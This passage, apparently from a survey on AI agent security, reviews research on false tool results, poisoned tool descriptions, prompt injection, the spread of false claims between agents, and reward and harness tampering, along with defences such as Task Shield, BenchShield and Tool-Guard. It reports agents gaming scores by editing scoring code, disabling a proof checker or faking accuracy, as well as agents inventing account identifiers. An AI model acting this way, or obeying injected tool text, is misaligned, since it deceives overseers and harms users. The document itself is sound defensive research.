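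| History given to the agent | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1 |
| With a neutral note added | 50.6 |
| With a truthful note naming the error and the correct value | 65.8 |
| Rewritten so that the agent appears to have entered the correct value | 43.7 |

The last two versions of the history contain the same correct value. If the agent only copied whatever value it saw, it should have done better with the rewritten history than with the unedited one, which shows the wrong value, but it did worse. One explanation is that agents use the history to see what remains to be done and stop attending to places marked as finished. This can't be the whole explanation, because about two thirds of the loss occurred at other places in the grid, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism to explain that part.

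The truthful note beat the neutral note by 15.2 points, 11.6 of which came at the place it named. In a further test, a note containing only the correct value kept most of the benefit, while a warning that named the wrong action and value without giving the right one had no clear effect. Telling the agent that something is wrong may therefore help little if the operator doesn't know the right answer. The truthful note also came as a message from the user, whereas the rewritten entry appeared as the agent's own action. A user's correction may influence models more than their own records do, whether or not either is true.

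The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had written to a database. They then independently varied whether the change was actually in the database and whether the agent's record reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each of the four combinations, with 1,040 runs in total. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed.

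| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28.5 | 45.4 |
| Change is present | 48.9 | 38.5 |

A false report of success lowered performance by 17 percentage points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. The agents sometimes checked reported successes, repeating the request in 53% of runs when the change was missing and in 10% when it was present. False reports of failure caused duplicates. In tasks where the original step had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure, compared with 4% after a true success. At least this model could therefore book the same flight twice after a false error.

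Six more models continued from the same points. Of the eight models in total, six showed an effect of the report that clearly depended on the true state of the database. It was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect, because it repeated the request more than half the time whatever the record and the database contained. Part of the difference between the reports' effects may come from their wording, since the failure report included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success report was the app's ordinary confirmation.

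The experiments weren't designed to mislead the agents as effectively as possible, and Pakhomov and colleagues caution that an adversary might achieve more than their results show. A malicious tool could produce the worst combination in the table just by confirming an action it never carried out. Deleting failed steps from an agent's history may not help. Pakhomov and colleagues cite experiments by Gumaan on small models, in which agents that retried with the failed step deleted repeated the failed call most often.

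### False claims passed between agents

When agents work in teams, a false belief can reach agents that never saw the original source. If five agents each make ten decisions using B's false success rate, they lose 150 in total.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted a model of epidemics to this problem. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the false claim by round *t*. In the next round it is

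s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π (1 − β × s_j(t))]

The product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. β is the chance that one convinced agent passes the claim on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. For five agents that all read one another's messages, Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. With that β, one convinced colleague has a 37% chance of convincing an agent in one round, and four together have an 84% chance. It isn't sound reasoning for an agent to be more persuaded by four colleagues than by one if all four got the claim from the same source, though the formula may still describe how agents behave.

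When few agents have adopted the claim, the model predicts that adoption will grow if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly messages circulate back through it. For the five agents above, ρ is 4 and the condition easily holds. In a one-way chain, where each agent only passes its work to the next, ρ is 0, so the model predicts no growth. But the chain in Xie and colleagues' test still reached 92% adoption, because a claim can reach every agent in a single pass. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, and a chain that fails to meet it isn't necessarily safe.

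The β values were fitted using a random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted the codeword if its output contained it. The values therefore measure how readily agents repeat something, which isn't quite the same as believing it.

#### Planted errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in teams of three or four agents. The teams were built with six popular software frameworks, but the researchers don't name the language model that ran the agents. The error reached every agent in five of the frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth, LangChain, even though some teams included a reviewer.

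How far an error spread depended heavily on which agent it started from. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error planted in the coordinator reached the whole team, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached an average of 15.9% of the team in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Later corrections also came after more contaminated rounds, an average of 3.9 for corrections at the sixth step compared with 1.0 at the second. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that false consensus becomes harder to reverse. But the measure counts only the contamination that built up before the correction, so it shows that delay does harm but doesn't show that late corrections fail.

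The notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, an advantage most attackers would lack. In a separate experiment, the attacker could only add one message. A plainly stated false claim reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in every setting but one, where the rate was 46.7%. When the attacker presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security measure, it succeeded in 77 to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32 to 52% in CrewAI. Those presentations appeal to authority and press the agents to act, so they combine false information with something close to prompt injection. A false claim may spread through the team almost automatically, but only if the first agent accepts it.

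Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it kept the error out of the final result in 32% of runs on average. A stricter system splits each message into claims, compares them with a record of confirmed ones, verifies new ones, and sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them. It kept the error out in 94% of runs but used about 4.5 times as many tokens per safe result. When Xie and colleagues removed the step that blocks or returns bad claims, the system still detected them but passed them on to the next agent, and the rate fell to 3%.

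#### Cases where errors shrink

Later agents in a chain can reduce the errors of earlier ones. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write and revise answers on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored each claim, with higher scores for claims that established facts supported less well. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Between one agent and the next, 54.6% of the claims they tracked became correct or less wrong, and 7.3% became worse.

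Some of this improvement came from agents making fewer claims. Agents deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2% of the claims, and factual accuracy over the chain fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The models also seem to have always written in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The published average for GPT-5.3 exactly matches that of the first position, and the average for Llama-3-70B matches that of the last position in the longer chains. The falling score could therefore partly reflect differences between the models. Running the same models in a different order would separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position.

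The models in these chains also made the errors themselves, on subjects where later agents could check a doubtful claim against their own knowledge. Scores were lowest for photosynthesis and DNA, where the facts are well established. Agents have no comparable knowledge for checking a false notice about their company's data source or an inflated success rate for a tool none of them has used.

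## Integrity checks on the agent's objective

An operator can detect a change to the agent's objective by comparing the stored version with an approved copy. Such checks work well on the parts of an objective that can be stored, but other parts exist only while the agent is working.

### What an operator can hash or sign

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, so an operator who keeps the approved fingerprint out of an attacker's reach can detect any edit. A digital signature also shows who approved the file.

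| Part of the objective | Can the operator hash or sign it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The written goal | Yes | The agent obeys other text it reads |
| The utility or reward function | Yes, if it exists as numbers or code | The function was badly chosen from the start |
| The code that computes the score | Yes, together with its settings and libraries | An input changes how the code behaves |
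| The data that code reads | Fixed data, yes. For live data, the source can only sign each item | The source signs something false |
| The goal as the agent interprets it | No | The same words lead to different priorities |

Signing the written goal helps against a tool that poses as the user, one of the attacks in MCP Security Bench, because software around the agent can refuse to record an unsigned message as a new goal. But the language model still reads the message and may follow it, even though the stored goal hasn't changed.

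The agent's interpretation of its goal isn't stored in a separate file that the operator could hash. Hashing the model's weights confirms that the operator is running the approved model, but that model may interpret the same goal differently after reading different material. For example, the models that Yamin and colleagues tested acted as though deferring had become worse once they had the true probabilities of illness.

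Agents that keep learning are also difficult to protect, because their reward function may be meant to change. A hash check flags every update, legitimate or not, so someone has to review each new version before approving its hash.

### Threat lists that separate goals from beliefs

*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) lists nine threats to AI agents, called ATFAA (Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents), and six groups of countermeasures, called SHIELD.

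| Threat | What the attacker does | Main countermeasure in SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning path hijacking | Plants misleading material that diverts the agent's reasoning | Heuristic monitoring |
| Objective corruption and drift | Changes the agent's goals or rewards, at once or gradually | Heuristic monitoring |
| Knowledge and memory poisoning | Puts falsehoods in stored knowledge | Integrity verification |
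| Unauthorised actions | Gets the agent to exceed its permissions | Segmentation, escalation control |
| Resource manipulation | Makes the agent waste computation | Segmentation |
| Identity spoofing | Poses as a trusted user or agent | Escalation control, segmentation, integrity verification |
| Manipulation of human trust | Uses the agent to deceive people | Decentralised oversight |
| Oversight saturation | Floods reviewers with minor alerts | Decentralised oversight |
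| Evasion of governance | Hides who did what | Tamper-resistant logs, heuristic monitoring |

Heuristic monitoring flags departures from an agent's usual behaviour. Segmentation isolates components from one another, escalation control limits permissions, and decentralised oversight divides approval among several reviewers.

The first three threats roughly match the distinction between false information and a changed objective. In Narajala and Narayan's example of hijacked reasoning, an agent approves improper transactions because someone planted contradictory financial criteria in its input. Their example of a corrupted agent is a security agent that has learned from manipulated feedback to value speed over verification. In their example of poisoned knowledge, an agent accepts a false exception to a security rule, logs an intrusion as permitted, and later treats its own log as evidence. B's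 false success rate would count as hijacked reasoning when the agent reads it and as poisoned knowledge once the agent saves it.

SHIELD's integrity verification includes cryptographic checks on an agent's code, model, data, memory and goals. Surprisingly, Narajala and Narayan assign this countermeasure to memory poisoning and identity spoofing, and leave objective corruption to heuristic monitoring alone. They list direct edits to a stored goal as one way to corrupt an objective, and a hash would be the obvious way to detect such edits. They also list gradual shifts caused by manipulated feedback, which a hash of the written goal would miss.

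Hashing also gives only limited protection against poisoned knowledge. It can reveal that someone altered a record after the agent saved it. But if a tool returns false information and the agent saves it, the hash will keep matching because the record hasn't changed.

Monitoring behaviour has a different weakness. If a false outage report makes the agent stop calling tool A, a monitor might detect the change, but it would detect the same change if A had really gone offline. If B's description was false from the agent's first day, calling B is the agent's usual behaviour, so there is no change to detect.

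Narajala and Narayan say their framework rests mainly on theoretical analysis, published research and expert consultation rather than extensive attacks on live systems. Seven researchers and practitioners reviewed the threat list. The paper doesn't measure how often the countermeasures would stop an attack, so the table is better read as a checklist than as evidence that the pairings work.

The security organisation OWASP (2025) has since published its own list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents, with input from more than 100 contributors. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a summary from a finance-industry foundation, lists "Agent Goal Hijack" first and has a separate entry for poisoned memory and context. LatticeFlow, a company that assesses AI systems, describes goal hijacking as including the manipulation of an agent's objectives, task selection or "decision pathways",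 for example through deceptive tool outputs. On that reading, B's operator could hijack the agent's goal with a false success rate, without changing the goal itself. ATFAA's narrower categories show more clearly that signing the goal addresses only part of the problem.

### Comparing each action with the user's task

An operator can test whether each action serves the stored goal, instead of looking for changes to the goal itself. In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) built a three-step check of this kind for agents that may read injected instructions.

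1. A language model extracts the instructions in every message, including any hidden in tool results. The user's own instructions become the list of goals.
2. The model scores each remaining instruction and each proposed tool call from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each goal, then adds up the scores.
3. If the total is exactly 0, the shield blocks the tool call or warns the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. It passes a suspicious tool result on to the agent with a warning attached instead of deleting it.

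They tested the shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do travel, office, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, served as both the agent and the shield. The strongest of three attacks succeeded in 47.7% of cases without the shield and 2.1% with it. Under that attack, the agent completed 69.8% of its users' tasks with the shield and 50.1% without it. Most of the attacks that got past the shield were on banking tasks, where 6.3% still succeeded.

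The results also give a rough idea of how much false alarms reduce task completion. On the travel tasks, the two weaker attacks never succeeded, with or without the shield, so the shield could only interfere with legitimate work. With the shield, the agent's completion rate fell from 77.1% to 70.7% under one attack and from 72.1% to 67.9% under the other. On the office tasks, where these attacks also never succeeded, the rate rose by one or two points. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

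An action fails the check only if it contributes nothing to the user's goal. This tolerance is useful because many legitimate steps help the user only indirectly, but it also allows the chained steps that Patlan and colleagues describe, in which a search for nearby restaurants gave an agent a reason to look up the user's address. Some requests also let a tool's output determine part of the goal. Jia and colleagues point out that an agent asked to "complete my to-do list" must take its tasks from the list. An attacker who can add an item to the list can therefore add a task that passes the check.

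The check also cannot rank actions that all serve the goal. Calling A, calling B and asking the user each contribute to finishing the task, so all three pass. To detect that B is the wrong choice, the shield would have to estimate each option's expected utility, which requires accurate success rates.

*AlignmentCheck*, an experimental part of Meta's open-source guard software, compares the whole sequence of an agent's actions with the user's stated objective, so it has a better chance of detecting a harmful sequence whose steps each look reasonable. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the paper that introduces it, reports strong results on Meta's own goal-hijacking benchmark when Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 4 Maverick does the checking, and also evaluates it on AgentDojo. Both benchmarks test attacks that divert an agent from its task, so good results on them are little evidence that AlignmentCheck would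 catch an agent that does the right task with the wrong tool.

The paper lists misleading tool output among the threats that *AlignmentCheck* covers. That seems right when the output leads the agent to do something unrelated. If the output only overstates B's reliability, the checking model reads the same figure in the record and will probably judge the call to B sensible.

Checking every action also causes more false alarms. If a check wrongly stops 2% of legitimate actions, independently each time, it will interrupt about a third of 20-action tasks. An operator might accept that for bank transfers but would probably switch the check off for web searches.

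### Agents that tamper with their own scores

Some objectives are scores, and an agent that can edit the scoring code may raise its score without doing the work. Three studies from 2026 examine the steps between an agent's work and its reward. In these studies the agent usually does the tampering, whereas reward poisoning comes from an outsider who wants to change what the agent learns. An outsider with the same access could edit the same files, so some of the protections apply to both.

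#### Locking the code that computes the score

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks, including image classification, and asked them to improve a test score. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including the program that calculated the score. They could cheat by rewriting that program or by training on the hidden test data.

One protection hashed the scoring program to detect edits and calculated the official score with a clean copy outside the workspace. Another blocked access to the test data during training. The table shows how often each kind of cheating succeeded. The scripted attacks were written to cheat, while the ordinary agents were only told to improve the score.

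| Protection | Scripted edit of the scoring code | Scripted use of test data | Cheating by ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean scoring code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The external copy protects the score. With a hash alone, the operator could have detected that the agent had edited the scoring program but would not have known the correct score. With ordinary agents, the median run took 25 to 31% longer using the clean scoring code.

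The 50% figure combines two agent designs, so one may have edited the scoring code nearly every time and the other hardly ever. The models, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen1.5-7B, were both small and old. Any change to the scoring program counted as an attempt, even if the model wasn't trying to cheat. The control runs produced no false alarms, but the control agent made no edits, so those runs couldn't show whether the detectors would wrongly flag an honest edit.

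#### Following the whole path to the reward

An unchanged scoring program can still give a false score. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. The agent submitted an invalid proof and a setting that switched off part of the checker. A separate, isolated system rebuilt the submission from scratch and awarded full marks. In another task, the agent found the hidden answers on the public internet, copied them into the required format and again got full marks. Checking the scoring program's hash would not have detected either problem, because the program was unchanged.

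BenchShield therefore records how information and control move between the agent and the score. It looks for seven kinds of failure:

- The agent sees protected information.
- The agent changes files that belong to the scorer.
- Undeclared material enters the scoring process.
- The score comes from an untrusted source.
- A crash or malformed output counts as success.
- Protected information leaks through logs or feedback, or remains from an earlier run.
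- The test accepts work that doesn't meet its real purpose.

Software can check the first six against records from the computer running the test. The seventh requires a judgment about what the task was for, and BenchShield assigns that judgment to language-model auditors.

The researchers tested it on 144 runs, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditing model. Some of the honest runs were on tasks with a flaw that the agent could have exploited but didn't.

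| Type of run | Runs | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no flaw available | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, flaw available | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield wrongly flagged 3 of the 84 honest runs as exploits. In 2 of the 60 exploits, it found the flaw but wrongly reported that the agent hadn't used it. The published accuracy of 96% leaves out the 18 runs without a verdict. Counting those, BenchShield reached the right verdict in 84% of runs. A language model that was given only the agent's transcript, the task and the result had an accuracy of 36%, so the records from outside the agent made a large difference. But the exploits were replays of known ones, and new ones might be harder to recognise.

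Zheng and colleagues also examined 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 and found reward hacking in 69% of them, though this figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in general. Agents typically first attempted it about 60% of the way through a run, after legitimate work, so checking the files only at the start would have been too early.

Running the scorer in a separate environment was the most effective way to prevent these exploits. For each of the first four kinds of failure, it blocked them in 82 to 95% of the affected tasks. No form of isolation helped when the scorer treated a crash as a success or when the test measured the wrong thing.

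#### Auditing agents that rewrite their own software

Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the software that connects the language model to its tools, memory and tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) defines harness tampering as changes that make an agent look better without improving it, or that break rules about access and record-keeping. In the paper's opening example, two lines hidden among useful edits replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score just before the program saves it.

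Researchers inserted pairs of edits into real harness changes. The two edits in each pair appeared to have the same purpose, but only one was tampering. Auditing models then had to find the tampering in the full set of changes.

| Auditing model | Tampering missed | Harmless edits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 21.0% | 6.2% |
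| GPT 5.6 Luna | 25.1% | 6.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.3% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 51.8% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | 0.2% |

Training Qwen on similar examples lowered the share of tampering it missed to 16.6%, but it then flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits. GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the inserted edits, which might have helped it find them, though Claude Opus 5 did almost as well.

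Wang and colleagues then had Luna audit published runs of five systems. It reported tampering in 84.6% of iterations of ADAS, 73.6% of HyperAgents, 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine, 29.6% of ScientistOne and 18.3% of AFlow. ScientistOne, which automates research, doesn't rewrite its own harness, but its agents edit their workspace and shared settings. The researchers checked only a sample of Luna's findings by hand. If Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, it would flag 48% of harmless changes containing ten edits. The real figure is probably lower, because the test edits resembled tampering more than most ordinary edits do. Even so, the audit's percentages are weak evidence of how common tampering is.

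Undetected tampering may also last a long time. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some changes that Luna flagged in the first ten iterations were still part of the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

Locks and audits are meant to stop an agent from tampering, but a designer can also remove some of its reasons to tamper. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, describes a design that does this, called current-reward-function optimisation. Atinafu and Cohen build on this group's earlier research into reward tampering, as do Wang and colleagues.

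Suppose an agent plans ahead and knows it could alter its reward function. Let Rₖ be the function in force at a future step *k*, and sₖ the situation at that step. An agent that wants the largest total reward signal chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σₖ E[Rₖ(sₖ)]

This includes any reward it would get after rewriting the function. Everitt and colleagues' agent uses its present function for every future step:

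Σₖ E[R_now(sₖ)]

With a fourth option, the agent in the three-option example can give up 1 unit of utility to rewrite its reward function so that doing nothing earns 100. The first kind of agent values this option at 99 and prefers it to tool A, which is worth 7. The second kind uses its present function, under which an unfinished task is worth 0, so it values the rewrite at −1 and calls tool A.

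The design removes the agent's incentive to give itself an easier reward, but it doesn't stop other people from changing the function. If an attacker has already lowered the value of success to 2, the agent uses that value and chooses B. It may also resist repair. Under the altered function, A is worth −0.2 and B is worth 0, so the agent expects to lose 0.2 on each later decision if its operator restores the correct value and it goes back to choosing A. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take such future changes into account from agents that plan as if their function would stay the same. The second kind has no reason to resist repair, but it may start plans that it abandons once its function changes.

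An agent can also falsify the reward function's input without changing the function. Suppose the function gives a reward of 10 whenever a record marks the task as complete, and the agent can falsely mark it complete for a penalty of 1. Under the present function, this is worth 9, more than the 7 from calling A. Everitt and colleagues propose basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the raw record. An agent that made the false entry itself knows that the work isn't done, so it expects no reward. But if a tool makes the false entry, the agent may believe it and stop working, even though its reward function is unchanged.

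This design assumes that the agent has an explicit reward function and uses it to evaluate predicted futures. A language model given a goal in ordinary words usually has no such function. A developer could imitate the design by having a separate program score each plan against the approved goal, including plans that would change the goal. The scores would still depend on predictions of what each plan will achieve.

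### A correct objective with false beliefs

Every check in this section can pass even if B's operator lies about B's success rate. The stored goal matches its fingerprint, success is still worth 10, and calling B serves the user's task. The agent's current reward function favours B because the agent believes B succeeds 95% of the time.

The checks protect the utilities U(o) but not the probabilities P(o | a). Even with success fixed at 10 and every price accurate, false probabilities alone can make any of the three options look best. An agent that believes both tools always fail will ask the user. If it believes that B always succeeds and A always fails, it will call B. False probabilities can also harm the user as much as a corrupted objective can. Lowering the value of success to 2 makes the agent choose B over A, and so does raising B's claimed success rate to 0.95. Either change leaves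 the user 3 worse off.

Asking another model to confirm that the agent is still pursuing the right goal doesn't protect against false information if that model has the same information. The second agent that Zhu and colleagues used to check research reports had this problem. Comparing the claimed success rate with the tool's actual results would help, but that checks the information rather than the agent's objective.

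A matching objective is still useful in an investigation. If the operator keeps a signed copy of the objective and tamper-resistant logs of what the agent read, an investigator can put the recorded claims into the approved utility function and check whether they lead to the choice the agent made. If B ranks first at its claimed rate of 0.95 but second to A at its true rate of 0.5, the false claim is enough to explain the choice. If A ranks first even with the recorded claims, the investigator should look for an injected instruction, a change in how the agent interpreted its goal, or an error in its reasoning.

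## Checks on tool descriptions and tool results

B's operator can lie about B's success rate without changing the agent's objective, so whoever runs the agent also needs checks on the information it receives. These checks can cover who made a statement, whether anyone altered it afterwards, or whether it is true.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Answer for B's claimed 95% success rate |
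|---|---|---|
| Who said it? | The provider's digital signature | B's operator |
| Has anyone altered it since? | A signature or a hash | No |
| Is it true? | Results that B's operator doesn't control | No, B succeeds half the time |

Signatures let the agent detect whether someone altered a provider's results in transit, and they prevent the provider from later denying what it claimed. But they don't verify the claim, so B's operator can still sign a false success rate.

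### Tool receipts

Agents sometimes misreport what their tools did, for example by describing a call that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a way to catch this using the runtime, the software that carries out the calls a language model requests.

1. The model requests a call, and the runtime makes it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as senders or prices.
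3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
4. The model receives the output and the receipt's ID. It writes its answer and labels each claim as a tool result, an inference, an outside source and so on.
5. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts.

If the model cites a tool call that never took place, no receipt exists and the model can't forge one. If it reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the difference.

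Basu tested this on 1,800 prepared answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error.

| Error in the agent's answer | Detected |
|---|---|
| A call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

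The program also flagged 4% of the accurate answers, and checking against receipts took less than 15 milliseconds per answer. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types, which were equally common, average 87%. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch than inserted ones.

Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula leaves out both that number and the key facts. A developer should add both before copying the design.

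Because the agent's own runtime signs the receipt, the receipt proves only what the runtime received. If someone altered the result before it arrived, the receipt records the altered version. Basu also states that a receipt remains valid when the tool returned wrong data. Suppose the status checker falsely reports an outage and the agent tells its user that tool A is offline. The answer matches the receipt, so it can get the label "Fully Verified". In the tests, claims with that label were correct 98.7% of the time, but Basu put the errors in the agents' answers, not in the tools' results, so the figure doesn't apply to tools that return false results.

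### When one tool's description affects another tool

An agent usually reads the descriptions of all its tools before calling any of them. In cross-tool description poisoning, text in one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. This attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, whereas the malicious companion tools that Li, Cui and colleagues built had to be called to do harm.

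*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to move money between two accounts. The agent has a tool for backing up account information, but doesn't need it for this task. The tool's description falsely presents emailing the account details to an outsider as a necessary step before a transfer. The agent adds the email to its plan and sends it with a legitimate email tool. Anyone who inspects the calls afterwards will see the email tool but not the backup tool, which the agent never called.

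Their defence, Tool-Guard, uses what they call isolated planning:

1. All tools start on a general list. A separate list, for tools whose use seems to have been influenced, starts empty.
2. At each step, the agent's planner proposes a next action from each list, seeing only that list's descriptions. It can also answer that no tool on the list is suitable.
3. If both lists produce a call, the software picks one by a fixed rule or at random.
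4. Before the call runs, a language model checks whether the tool fits the user's task. It also checks whether details such as a recipient come from the user's request or an earlier tool result.
5. If the call passes both checks, the agent makes it. If not, the software moves the called tool to the separate list and the planner tries again, with at most three attempts for the same call.

In the example, the outsider's address appears in neither the request nor an earlier result, so the call fails and the email tool moves to the separate list. The planner considers the email tool without seeing the backup tool's description, so it no longer has a reason to send the email. The email tool remains available in case the user's task really needs it.

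Shi and colleagues poisoned about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, mostly ones that agents rarely use, and ran its 97 tasks. The table gives percentages of tasks.

| Agent's model | Attack succeeds, no defence | Attack succeeds, Tool-Guard | Completed without attack, no defence | Completed without attack, Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 | 0 | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.3 | 2.1 | 76.3 | 72.2 |
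| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0 | 1.0 | 69.1 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 1.0 | 64.9 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1 | 1.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

GPT-4o's loss of about four percentage points amounts to four tasks, and results varied by about as much between repeated runs with the defence. With GPT-4o-mini, adding Tool-Guard multiplied token use by 1.45 and running time by about 3.7. None of the five older defences tested on GPT-4o did as well. The best of them, which removes tools that seem irrelevant to the task, let 10.3% of attacks through.

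The checks on each call provide nearly all the protection. With the checks but without the two lists, GPT-4o fell for the attack as rarely as it did with the full system, but it completed fewer tasks. It completed 55.7% without an attack, compared with 72.2% for the full system, and 26.8% under attack, compared with 58.8%. Isolation lets the agent continue after a blocked call, but it may be weaker than the paper describes. The prompt template in the appendix puts both lists in a single query, so a planner that received that query could still read the poisoned description.

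The attacks in these tests were instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. A false success rate would probably pass both checks, since a call to B serves the task and can use details the user supplied. If another tool's description contains the false claim that A is offline, the agent doesn't propose a call to A, so the software has no such call to check.

### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

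Some designs separate the text that determines an agent's actions from the data those actions use. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. One language model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. Another model, which can't call tools, reads untrusted material and extracts values such as a date or an address, so a web page can supply a value but can't add a step to the plan. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and applies the operator's rules before each tool call.

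However, a false value can change what an approved plan does. Suppose the plan is to look up two tools' success rates, calculate their expected utilities and call the better tool. If an attacker falsely lists B's success rate as 95%, the program follows the plan and calls B, so the attacker has chosen the action. Even a plan with no choices is vulnerable, because a false account number on an invoice can send an approved payment to the wrong person.

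Tracking the source of each value helps because an operator could then forbid the program from using a provider's figures about its own tool, or from paying an account number that came from an email. Such rules exclude sources that have a reason to lie, but the program must then get the same information elsewhere, and that source may also be wrong. The planner also needs descriptions of the tools before it can write the program. As Shi and colleagues point out, developers have usually treated these descriptions as trusted, so a false one can mislead the planner before the separation begins.

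### Blocking unsafe actions one at a time

Blocking an agent's unsafe tool calls doesn't ensure that it finds the right ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a study in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The original study doesn't show that blocking caused the low completion rate.

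The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The agents had to follow rules about confirming a customer's identity and getting approval before making changes. A verifier could reject a proposed action and explain why, and the agent had up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the last one went ahead anyway. The same model, either GPT-OSS-20B or the smaller GLM-4-9B, acted as both agent and verifier.

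The 94% is a percentage of proposed actions, not tasks, and applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without a verifier and with one that knew the rules.

| Model and tasks | Safely, no verifier | Safely, verifier | In total, no verifier | In total, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0 | 0 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0 | 0.6 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
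| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 | 4.7 | 28.7 | 25.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Safe completion was close to zero without a verifier, and blocking mostly failed to raise it. Total completion barely changed, but the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens under the two designs with a verifier. This extra token use is the "tax" in the title.

Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks involved invented identifiers. In one case without a verifier, a user hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up an account under a made-up name and postcode. The simulated shop accepted them, and the agent completed the task. The 94% is hard to reconcile with the finding that nearly every successful shop run broke a rule. A possible explanation is that the verifier seldom recognised invented identifiers, since Sah and colleagues say that text-only verifiers struggle to tell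 where a value came from.

One proposed check is software that rejects any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session. This would stop the agent from using an account number it made up, but it would accept a false number returned by a tool, because that number would already have appeared in the session.

Dantas and colleagues note that nobody has independently replicated the result and give it their lowest certainty rating. Both models are also small, and stronger ones may recover better from a rejected action.

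### Checking a result by running the task again

An agent that can repeat a query or inspect the original data may be able to correct a false tool result. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested this with agents that analyse small tables of data such as sales and stock. Software between the agent and its tools altered some results but left the tables unchanged. For example, it might attach the highest revenue to the wrong shop, which a check for implausible amounts would not catch.

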